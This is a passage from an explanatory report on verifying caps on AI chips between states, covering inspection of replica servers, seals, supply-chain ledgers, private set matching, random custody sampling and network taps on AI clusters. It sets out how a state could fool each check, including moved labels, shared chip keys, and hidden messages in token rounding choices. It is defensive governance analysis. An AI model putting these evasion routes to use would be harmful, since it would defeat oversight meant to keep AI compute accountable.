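These are mostly still allegations. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the court had moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, although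 EconoTimes more recently gave 3 May as his next court date. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and the company says the defendants deceived it.

### What a replica can't do

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors can recognise a false entry. If they only read serial numbers and someone has moved the stickers, they could check all 2,107 servers and find nothing wrong. A stricter test on a few servers would be much more useful. Testing one server would have been enough if every server in the warehouse was a replica, and five random tests would have had a 97% chance of finding a replica even if half the servers were real.

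Inspectors can expose a non-working box by trying to turn it on, but a smuggler who expects this can install a cheap computer that runs the fans and displays a plausible start-up screen. Inspectors therefore need tests that are expensive to defeat.

| Check | Non-working replica | Improved replica |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the serial numbers | Passes with moved labels | Passes with moved labels |
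| Turn it on | Fails | Passes with a cheap computer inside |
| Open the case | Fails if the GPUs are missing | May pass with broken or imitation GPUs |
| Signed challenge, with outside links blocked | Fails | Fails unless someone has extracted the real chip's key |

The signed challenge is the strongest test because a replica would need a secret that only the real chip holds. It still has to include the precautions against relays, because the real servers in this case were allegedly running in China, where their new owners could have answered a challenge forwarded from the warehouse. Opening a server's case is a good second test, since it might reveal a radio transmitter or fewer GPUs than declared. It would also help with A100s and other chips that can't attest, although an inspector can't identify a working chip by looking at it.

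Stored servers are awkward to test because they have no power or cooling. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running all 2,107 servers at once would take about 21 megawatts, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. Inspectors could bring a generator and test a few randomly chosen servers one at a time. If the owner refused, they would have only the labels to rely on.

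The building can also provide evidence. In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors say staff from Nvidia and Supermicro visited a data centre in September 2025 to check a buyer's plans for 130 servers. According to United Daily News, prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager in Taiwan concealed that the buyer had used a price quotation in place of a lease, and that the rented space could not support the servers. One defendant, a project manager at the data centre, denies the charges. An engineer could have checked the room's capacity by measuring its power supply and cooling, without relying on the paperwork.

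### Tags and seals between visits

An inspection only covers the day it takes place. The day after a server passes a signed challenge, the state could move it to a military base and return it before the next visit. A seal is meant to expose such a move.

A good seal has a pattern that even its manufacturer can't reproduce. The IAEA has used one made from a loop of many optical fibres. When an inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shone through the loop produces a pattern of bright and dark points. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with the seal at the next visit. Someone who opened the loop and fitted a new one would get a different pattern. A tag can work similarly, for example with reflective flakes scattered through clear resin. Removing the resin would disturb the flakes, so the tag is far harder to transfer than a serial-number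 sticker.

The secret key in a modern GPU already works as a tag, so physical tags are most useful for A100s and other chips that can't answer a challenge. Seals are useful for every GPU generation because they can attach a server to its rack or show that nobody has opened the server. They also make later visits faster, since an inspector can examine a seal without interrupting the server.

Repairs are the main drawback of seals. The example state has about 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If technicians had to open 5% of the servers in a year, they would break about 625 seals, or 12 a week. The agreement could require technicians to film each repair and keep the removed parts for inspection. It could also treat the server's chips as unverified until an inspector had tested them and resealed the server. Without such rules, a state could blame every broken seal on routine maintenance.

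Inspectors could also monitor entrances and exits, as they have done permanently at some facilities under nuclear treaties. A data centre has few doors large enough for a server, but a GPU fits in a bag, so guards would have to search people as well as trucks. This would be intrusive for a site of 2,500 chips, and monitoring all 40 sites would take a permanent staff. But it would catch undeclared chips on their way in, which seals on the existing servers can't do.

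## Finding chips that were never declared

Inspections of declared sites won't find the 20,000 chips that the example state keeps at eight undeclared sites. To show that a declaration is complete, the verifier needs a second list that the declaring party did not write and cannot edit. The verifier could try to make this list by searching for buildings, or get it from the companies that make and sell chips.

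### Searching for buildings

Satellites can find large data centres, but in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection may fail below about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

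The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, each of the eight hidden sites in the example holds 2,500 chips and would draw about 2.5 MW, well below 10 MW, where the classifier failed. Electricity records might help, because a data centre's consumption barely changes between day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and cold stores have a similar pattern, and the verifier would need cooperation from utilities that the state may control.

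Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips and their supply chain. They expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one, so a state could run a large project without a large building. Chips also pass through very few companies on their way to a data centre.

### From wafer to scrap

Almost every step in a chip's life leaves a record with someone other than its final owner.

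| Step | Record | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers processed, chips that pass testing | Chip factory, mostly TSMC | No final owner |
| Packaging | Chips joined to their memory | Mostly TSMC | No final owner |
| Memory | Stacks sold | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Some stacks are spares or go into other products |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers in each server | Companies such as Gigabyte and Supermicro | Staff may help a dishonest buyer |
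| Sale and export | Invoices, customs declarations | Maker, distributor, customs | First buyer may not be the user |
| Resale | Contract | Buyer and seller | Nobody else may know of it |
| Scrapping | Recycler's certificate | Owner and recycler | Easy to fake |

The factory records are the hardest to falsify, because several companies count the chips' components for their own billing. An H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 30,000 chips need 150,000 stacks. A maker that left those chips out of its sales ledger would also have to explain where the memory went. Outsiders can't yet do this check accurately. The *FAQ* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, describes a public dataset of the wafers, packaging and memory that leading chip designers use each quarter, but the dataset measures memory in dollars rather than stacks.

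Assembly records can help trace a chip once someone has found it. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, discovered in a Shanghai data centre, to a buyer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. Its records identified only the first buyer, and Gigabyte has asked that buyer for an explanation.

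Customs records depend on what the shipper writes on the form. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026, Malaysian officials at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers with AI chips declared as ordinary electronic goods. Even accurate records can't show how many chips stayed in a country if they cover only exports. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced US chips since July 2025 but requires none to import them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

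Scrapping leaves the weakest evidence, and outsiders often have to guess how many chips were scrapped. To estimate the fleet of CoreWeave, a large cloud company, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that the company retired about half of its 2022 GPUs during 2023.

### The stock balance

With these records, a verifier can calculate how many chips the state should have. If suppliers delivered 135,000 and the state retired 5,000, then

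$$135{,}000 - 5{,}000 = 130{,}000$$

The state declared 100,000, so 30,000 are unexplained.

Neither input is exact. Suppose the count of deliveries has a standard error, or typical error, of 2,500 and the count of retirements has one of 1,000. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is

$$\sqrt{2{,}500^2 + 1{,}000^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

A gap of 30,000 chips is 11 times the standard error, far too large to be a counting error. A gap of 3,000 is only 1.1 times the standard error, and an honest state would show a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. If the verifier raised the alarm only at gaps above 4,400, it would wrongly accuse an honest state about 5% of the time but catch a state hiding 3,000 chips only about 30% of the time. With that threshold, the verifier would have a 95% chance of catching a state that hid about 8,800 chips.

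Timing adds an error that doesn't average out. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler, and the final owner may receive the chips weeks or months later. A state that buys 60,000 chips a year and waits six weeks for them would always have about 7,000 in transit. These chips would look like an undeclared stock unless the verifier used the assembler's delivery dates.

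Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over suspected smuggling, is an example of such a gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 is too large for a counting error, but it doesn't show where the chips are, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any. Epoch AI's model allows that none may have gone to China. In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to fully inventory its GPUs. That could settle the matter if the lawyers test the chips themselves, but an inventory based on the company's own records would be another unverified declaration.

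### How many chips outsiders can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of the world's frontier AI chips are accounted for. Of 20.2 million chips, they report, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company and identified facilities that housed about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The 4.5 million without a named owner include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

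Epoch AI's own pages are consistent with these totals but show that they measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips could be quite different, and a cap on chips would need that number.

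The 15.7 million figure is an estimate, not a count of chips traced individually to their owners. Epoch AI starts from chip vendors' revenue and divides it among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power has no listed owner, and Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of that. For the 15% figure, Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so the other 85% isn't necessarily hidden.

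These estimates are useful for comparing countries and large companies, but too imprecise to test the example declaration. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. For 135,000 deliveries, that interval would be 90,000 to about 200,000. The state's declared and retired chips total 105,000, which is within that range, so public estimates could not reveal even the missing 30,000. Detecting an error as small as 2,700 requires the maker's own ledger.

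### Comparing the maker's ledger with the declaration

Chip makers prefer to keep their customer lists private, and the state has sealed its declaration for the same reason. The two sides can still compare their lists. One possible construction uses the cryptographic tools from the earlier sections:

1. At each sale, the maker makes a salted commitment to the chip's public key, type, buyer and date. The buyer signs a receipt.
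2. Every month, the maker publishes the root of a Merkle tree that contains all its sales to the state and the state's companies.
3. At the end of the quarter, the state publishes one root for its declared chips and another for its retired chips.
4. The maker privately opens its entries to the state, which proves in zero knowledge that every chip sold is on one of its two lists.

For the last step, the state can treat each key as a number. Let $k_i$ be the keys in the maker's ledger, $d_j$ the declared keys and $s_\ell$ the retired ones. The verifier picks a random number *x* after all the roots are public, and the state proves that

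$$\prod_i (x-k_i) = \prod_j (x-d_j)\,\prod_\ell (x-s_\ell)$$

If the keys on both sides are the same, the products agree for every *x*. If they differ, the products agree for at most 135,000 values of *x* out of about $10^{77}$, so a randomly chosen *x* would almost certainly expose the difference. The example state has 135,000 factors on the left and 105,000 on the right. The verifier never sees a key, and the state can hide the totals by padding its lists with blank entries that contribute a factor of 1.

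An honest state that lost one server would fail an exact proof. The state could instead put lost chips on a third list and prove that the list contains fewer than, say, 100.

An alternative is private set intersection, the method for finding a chip that appears on two companies' lists. The verifier would see 135,000 disguised keys from the maker, of which 30,000 would have no match. Unlike a failed proof, this would show how many chips were not declared, but it would also reveal the total on each list.

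Either method shows only that two lists agree. The maker's early commitment stops it from changing its records of old sales to match a later declaration, but the maker could still have left a sale out of those records originally.

### Resale and smuggling

Resale is manageable if a chip stays on the last recorded owner's account until the next owner signs for it. The seller then has a reason to report the sale, because otherwise it must produce a chip it no longer has. The chain of sales can be long. Prosecutors in Singapore say that two companies bought 917 servers from a third in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A shell company could also sign for chips, pass them on and close down, so the agreement would need to limit who may sign.

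Smuggling is harder to deal with because the discrepancy appears in another buyer's records. Suppose the state obtained its 30,000 undeclared chips through a cloud company abroad. The maker's ledger would show 105,000 deliveries to the state. After 5,000 retirements, 100,000 would remain, exactly the number the state declared. The cloud company would be unable to account for 30,000 chips, but the verifier would learn this only if the company's country took part. Even then, the verifier wouldn't know where the chips had gone.

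The verifier could instead look at all the chips missing worldwide. The example state has declared 10,000 fewer chips than the cap allows, so it could be over the cap if more than 10,000 were missing anywhere. The real number is much larger. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 10% to 80%. With that many chips missing, a ledger alone could not show that a state that might have bought them is under the cap.

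### Older chips, domestic factories and collusion

Chips sold before the scheme began have no commitment from the time of sale. The maker can commit to its old invoices, but these list only the first buyers, not anyone who bought the chips later. Nvidia should at least be able to list the keys of its H100s and newer chips, because it certified each one. For the rest, the parties need a starting count based on owners' reports and inspections, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A period in which owners could declare old chips without penalty would probably help.

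Older chips will soon make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued and nobody scrapped any chips, those sold before the scheme began would provide about 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. Their falling share would not shrink a stockpile that a state had already hidden, such as 30,000 H100s.

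A state with its own chip industry poses a different problem, because a company under its control keeps the sales records. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance. A rival checking China's declaration against Huawei's sales records would be comparing two lists that the Chinese government could influence.

The verifier would then have to monitor the factory. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips each, and 70% of the chips work, for a total of 42,000 working chips. If it reports that only 65% work, it can declare 39,000 and hide the other 3,000. To catch this, inspectors would have to test the rejected chips or watch their destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because the plants are too large and complex, but a known factory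 could still underreport its output.

Private matching fails if a seller and a buyer collude to leave the same sale off their lists. Records from other companies make this harder. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make and package the chips it designs, so TSMC's count should match Nvidia's sales plus its unsold stock. Nvidia could still hide a sale by listing the chips as unsold. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, so auditors would have to count the stock in the warehouses. Collusion can also involve only a few employees, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro-linked case. The assembler's record of the final customer would then be false even though the maker's ledger was accurate.

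### Following chips from factory to destruction

The verifier could also check the custody of individual chips from factory to destruction. It would pick chips at random from the maker's ledger rather than from the state's declaration. The last recorded owner of each chip would have to do one of three things: point to the chip's entry in the sealed declaration and have the chip answer a challenge, show that someone else had signed for it, or prove that it was destroyed.

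In the example, 30,000 of the 135,000 chips in the ledger are missing from the state's lists, so each random draw has a 22% chance of selecting a missing chip, and twelve draws would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method also works for smaller gaps. If the maker had delivered 108,000 chips and the state had retired 5,000, hidden 3,000 and declared 100,000, the stock balance would detect the gap only about 30% of the time, while 107 random draws would have a 95% chance of finding a hidden chip. Each draw checks one particular chip, so errors in the totals don't matter, although the agreement would still have to allow for a few honest losses.

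The state's best response would be to claim it had scrapped the missing chips. If it listed 35,000 retirements instead of 5,000, both the stock balance and the private match would succeed. Inspectors should therefore witness the destruction. Each chip could answer one last challenge before someone crushed it, and the maker would then revoke its certificate. For 5,000 retirements a year, a monthly session of about 420 chips would be enough. Chips that can't attest would need a physical tag.

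Sampling could also uncover smuggling if the verifier drew chips from the maker's worldwide ledger. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China account for about 3% of the world's computing power. If they make up a similar share of physical chips, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one smuggled chip. The verifier would then know which buyer had last signed for it and could examine that buyer's other purchases, even if the chip was in one of the eight undeclared buildings.

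## Anchors for parties that do not trust the same chips

Trusting a signed reply from an H100 means trusting Nvidia, which holds the root key, and any government that can give Nvidia orders. A bank that rents GPUs can accept that, but a rival state may not.

### Who holds the root key

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an outsider read data from a chip or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and denied it again in December when it announced its monitoring service.

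The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, but Nvidia had no way to prove that none existed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) quotes a review that found no accepted method for showing that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. A backdoor can also affect more chips than an owner could tamper with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that even a state could hardly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, whereas a backdoor added during design or manufacturing spreads to a whole production run.

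The opposite problem arises when a state makes its own chips. Suppose the example state controls its chip maker and therefore holds the root key. It could build 130,000 chips but give them only 100,000 different keys, so that 30,000 declared chips each share a key with an undeclared twin. If inspectors found an undeclared twin running in a warehouse, its signed reply would match an entry on the list. With a trustworthy maker, the chip's key would be missing from the list, which would prove that the state had left the chip out. Inspectors could expose the duplication only by guarding the chip in the warehouse while colleagues challenged its twin at the declared site, with both chips cut off from the network.

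### Chips that both sides inspect

One remedy is to let both sides, such as two rival governments, examine the chip's design. Ansari describes a proposal for a "guarantee processor", a small security chip that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything going in and out. Its designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can audit them.

However, a blueprint doesn't show what the factory made. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip. Techniques for doing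 so may exist, but they would destroy the chip. The two sides could test a random sample, but finding no sabotage would be weak evidence if the laboratory could easily miss it.

Harack and colleagues see better prospects for simple devices outside the AI chip. These don't need the fastest transistors, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory, or test them afterwards without taking them apart. The nuclear precedent also favours simplicity. According to Cankaya, three decades of work failed to produce electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, except for extremely minimal chips. CIVET, one of the simpler systems, uses inspectable hardware to analyse radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

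### Physical checks without the chip's key

Inspectors can count racks, attach tags and watch doors without trusting any chip. Harack and colleagues expect states to tolerate this fairly well, because a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which the inspection is meant to cover anyway. States accepted inspectors at much more sensitive places under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The main objection is scale. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible and would use inspectors for each data centre's initial check, rechecks after maintenance and random visits.

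Inspectors who distrust the chip's key also can't rely on the signed challenge, their best test for replica servers. They could instead unplug a server from the network, give it a large new calculation and time the result. A replica with a cheap computer inside would take far too long. But the test would not catch a new chip that the state had listed as an older, slower model, because the owner can slow the chip down.

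For tags, the parties could use the resin with reflective flakes described earlier, which contains no electronics for either side to suspect. If an agreement caps the number of chips, physical checks might be enough at declared sites. These checks can't show what the chips are computing, though, so an agreement that restricts AI training or use needs another source of evidence.

### A tap at the edge of the cluster

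That evidence could come from the cables. A network tap copies the traffic that passes through a cable, and stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has installed 60 such devices in Frankfurt. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, adapt the idea for two parties that distrust each other's electronics. Combined with the audit procedure in Cankaya's working paper, it would work like this:

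1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a tap.
2. The tap overwrites the parts of each data packet's header in which the owner could hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacement values come from random numbers that the owner and the verifier generate together, much as they would to draw an inspection sample. The tap also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
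3. The tap hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only the signed hashes.
4. The owner stores the traffic itself, along with a manifest that says which hashes belong to which computing jobs.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner enters the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers, which check it against the hashes and rerun the jobs.

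The groups of packets don't always start and end where jobs do. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and an AI model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The owner's manifest has to record this so that the owner can find the right data when the verifier asks about that hash.

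The groups must also be large enough to prevent guessing. A hash of a single token would be as easy to crack as the unsalted hash of "Site 17: 2,500 chips", since a language model's vocabulary contains only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 100 packets at a time would solve this problem.

### Glass in place of a trusted chip

The verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes. Because the device handles the owner's confidential traffic, the owner needs to know that it sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that light entering one continues into both, gives the owner an exact copy of everything the device sends. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the device's output.

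The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the owner's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before sending it on. The owner could change the hashes during this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's device.

Only one party therefore needs to trust each electronic device, and the other party watches its output. Both parties have to trust the splitters, but these contain no logic or software, and Cankaya says either party can examine them with a microscope. If that isn't enough, the parties could make the splitters easy to swap out and send any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

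### Rerunning a chosen piece

Each hash binds the owner to the original traffic, so the owner can't substitute other traffic when the verifier asks about it. The owner also has to name a declared job that produces the same traffic when the computers run it again, and an invented job almost certainly wouldn't.

Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers for this, with one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same data, and their verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The fast AI chips that rerun the job can come from a supplier that nobody trusts, because a small, simple computer supervises them. It gives them the job's inputs but not the output that the owner claims. A sabotaged chip therefore couldn't copy the claimed output and could pass only by doing the calculation.

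Missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, counts as an outright failure by the owner. If the rerun gives a different output, or the three sets of computers disagree, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a software bug or a random hardware error. Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations open. The rules matter because a cheater could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, and a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

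The reruns also have to match the original exactly, which is hard because AI chips round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the next word the model produces. The owner would have to record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips, and how many requests it processed at once. Cankaya has written a program that uses such records to reproduce the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet optimised it for speed.

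### What researchers have built and measured

Nobody has yet built the complete tap. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing on real hardware.

Other groups have built some of the parts. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing, and it kept up with 100-gigabit links. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version wired directly into a configurable chip, so that there is no software to attack, and says nobody has made one.

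The cost figures are calculations too, but they suggest that storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, the same number as the example state declares. Running at full speed and sending each token separately, the cluster would produce 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Hard drives to store this traffic would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures are deliberate overestimates, and hashing larger groups of packets would greatly reduce the volume of hashes. The cost figures leave out guards, inspections and the computers for the reruns.

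Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Checking a random sample of the traffic this way might be practical, but checking all of it would not.

### A record of use, not a count of chips

The example state wrote and sealed its own list of chips. With a tap, the verifier's device computes each hash from the light in the cable, so the state can't choose what it commits to. The state still writes the manifest, but the verifier can test it against the measured traffic.

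But the measurement covers what the chips are doing, not how many there are. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from the problem they address. The state could install taps at all 40 declared sites and pass every audit while running 20,000 chips at its eight hidden sites.

Traffic can sometimes reveal undeclared chips at a declared site. Cankaya and colleagues assume that one GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens per second, so the 2,500 chips declared at Site 17 could produce about 5 million tokens per second. If audits confirmed that the site was sending out 8 million, the verifier would have good reason to look for more racks. The limit depends on the AI model, since smaller models run faster, but the reruns would show which model the site had used. A state could avoid detection by keeping the site's output below the limit, or by using the undeclared chips for work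 that sends out little data.

Cankaya also describes a memory test that could provide evidence about the hardware. The verifier fills a cluster's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. Reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2,500 of them should be able to hold 200 terabytes.

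This test could help when a licence holder has to show that it still has its chips, and it doesn't rely on a key inside them. However, cheap server memory might be able to stand in for missing GPUs. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's, let alone a GPU's memory from the ordinary memory beside it. The test also establishes only a minimum, so it can't reveal undeclared chips.

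### Every cable and every cluster

A tap is useful only if the owner has no other way to get data out. Inspectors would have to check the cabling, monitor who enters the building and what they touch, and watch for radio signals. Cankaya identifies radio and power lines as the hidden channels with the greatest capacity, and recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines. He thinks reducing all such leaks to less than a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

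At a kilobit per second, a stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years to leave the building, but a short message, such as the result of a weapons simulation, could get out in seconds. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden computation with a short output as the main remaining risk. Their proposal also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, so an owner could disguise instructions to its cluster as ordinary customer requests.

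The largest known leak goes through the tap itself. Small rounding differences give the owner some choice between words, and it can hide a message in those choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way even if the verifier reruns the jobs. With 200,000 GPUs at full output, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, Site 17 would need about six months. Exact reruns would largely close this channel, which makes the work on rounding more urgent.

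Taps on the cables between the AI chips inside the cluster could reveal hidden work directly. Those cables carry far more data, so Cankaya expects that taps there would have to record random samples. Monitoring AI training may require either such taps or a perimeter around the whole cluster, because the chips exchange so much data during training. Neither kind of tap would help with a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about.

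### The most wanted mechanisms are the least mature

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and judged how well each would suit an international treaty. The mechanisms that treaties need most were the least mature. They include meters inside chips that count calculations, cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

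Physical inspection, power monitoring and controls on the chip supply chain are important exceptions. Ansari also rates these highly for treaties, and considers all three at least partly deployable today. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, not the result of tests or a survey of experts, but the pattern is plausible. The immature mechanisms mostly concern what chips do, while the exceptions help to establish where chips are and how many exist. A cap of 110,000 chips is therefore closer to being verifiable than a limit on training.

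Ansari's list does not include taps at the edge of a cluster. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But a demonstration could involve a single server, and the harder job of securing a whole data centre against its owner would remain. If the physical security worked, states could use taps to verify limits on AI use years before new chips with built-in meters became common.

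## How much secrecy each anchor costs

The example state sealed its list so that a rival would learn only that its total is under 110,000. Every anchor that could confirm the list also reveals something more to someone, such as the address of a site or the date of a purchase. Some leaks are obvious, but others come from details as small as a rack number.

### Necessary and incidental disclosure

A check's necessary disclosure is whatever follows from the statement it confirms. For example, a verifier that confirms the state has at most 110,000 chips also learns that the state doesn't have 200,000. Anything else the verifier learns is incidental disclosure.

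Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true, could have written a record of the check that looks just like a real one. The proof about the cap passes this test because the verifier could write such a record by choosing the challenges and answers together, so it learns nothing more from a real record. The test also works for inspections. An inspector's notes on Site 17 fail it, because nobody could draw the building's floor plan knowing only that the national total is under 110,000.

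Harack and colleagues point out that a check with no incidental disclosure might involve no trade-off between transparency and security. The same is true if a rival's intelligence agencies already know everything the check would reveal. A chip declaration contains little besides location and computing capacity, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says the trade-off is sharpest where those details could give away other strategic secrets.

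### Who learns what

If the chips send their attestation replies straight to the verifier, the verifier can recognise each chip by its key from one quarter to the next and learn how often chips fail or change owners. The replies also contain hashes of the firmware, so a rival could pick out the chips that run an old version with a known security flaw. The state can prevent both leaks by keeping the replies to itself and giving the verifier a zero-knowledge proof about them.

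Timing reveals a chip's location to whoever runs the landmark servers, and several landmarks together may locate it much more precisely than the agreement requires. An honest owner can reveal less by delaying replies. If the limit is 2 milliseconds, each chip can reply just before the limit, and only to its assigned landmark. The landmark's operator then learns only that the chip is within 300 km.

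Inspectors see the most. They learn a site's address, size and layout, and they can identify its suppliers from the labels on the equipment. The cabling also shows how many chips can work together on one job, which is a clue to the largest AI model the site could train.

A chip maker's ledger records the buyer and date of every sale. The maker already knows this information, but comparing the ledger with the declaration can reveal some of it to the verifier. For example, if the number of disguised keys jumps by 30,000 in April, a rival can guess that a large data centre is about to open.

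A network tap hides the content of the traffic, but if it sends one hash for every 100 packets, the number of hashes shows how busy the cluster is. A sudden drop might mean the owner has moved its chips from serving customers to training a new model. The owner can hide this by sending filler packets to keep the traffic constant, but it then has to store the filler too. Power meters reveal similar patterns. Baker and colleagues recommend that the parties vet and restrict both taps and meters.

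| Anchor | Incidental disclosure | Remedy | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Verifier can follow each chip and see its firmware version | Anonymous attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof about the replies | The number of chips, if the verifier receives a separate reply from each |
| Timing | Landmark operators learn where each chip is | One landmark per chip, with replies held back until just before the limit | The region |
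| Inspection | Inspectors learn addresses, site sizes, layouts and suppliers | Managed access | The address and size of every site they visit |
| Ledger | Verifier learns how many chips the state bought and when | Private matching, with blank entries added | Nothing new to the verifier, but the maker and its government still have the sales records |
| Tap | Verifier learns when the chips are busy | Filler traffic at a constant rate | The results of audits |

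### Estimating the total from eight visits

Individually harmless observations can add up to the number the state wanted to hide. Suppose inspectors visit 8 of the 40 sites, chosen at random, and count an average of 2,500 chips per site with a standard deviation of 1,250. Multiplying the average by 40 gives an estimated national total of 100,000, with a standard error of

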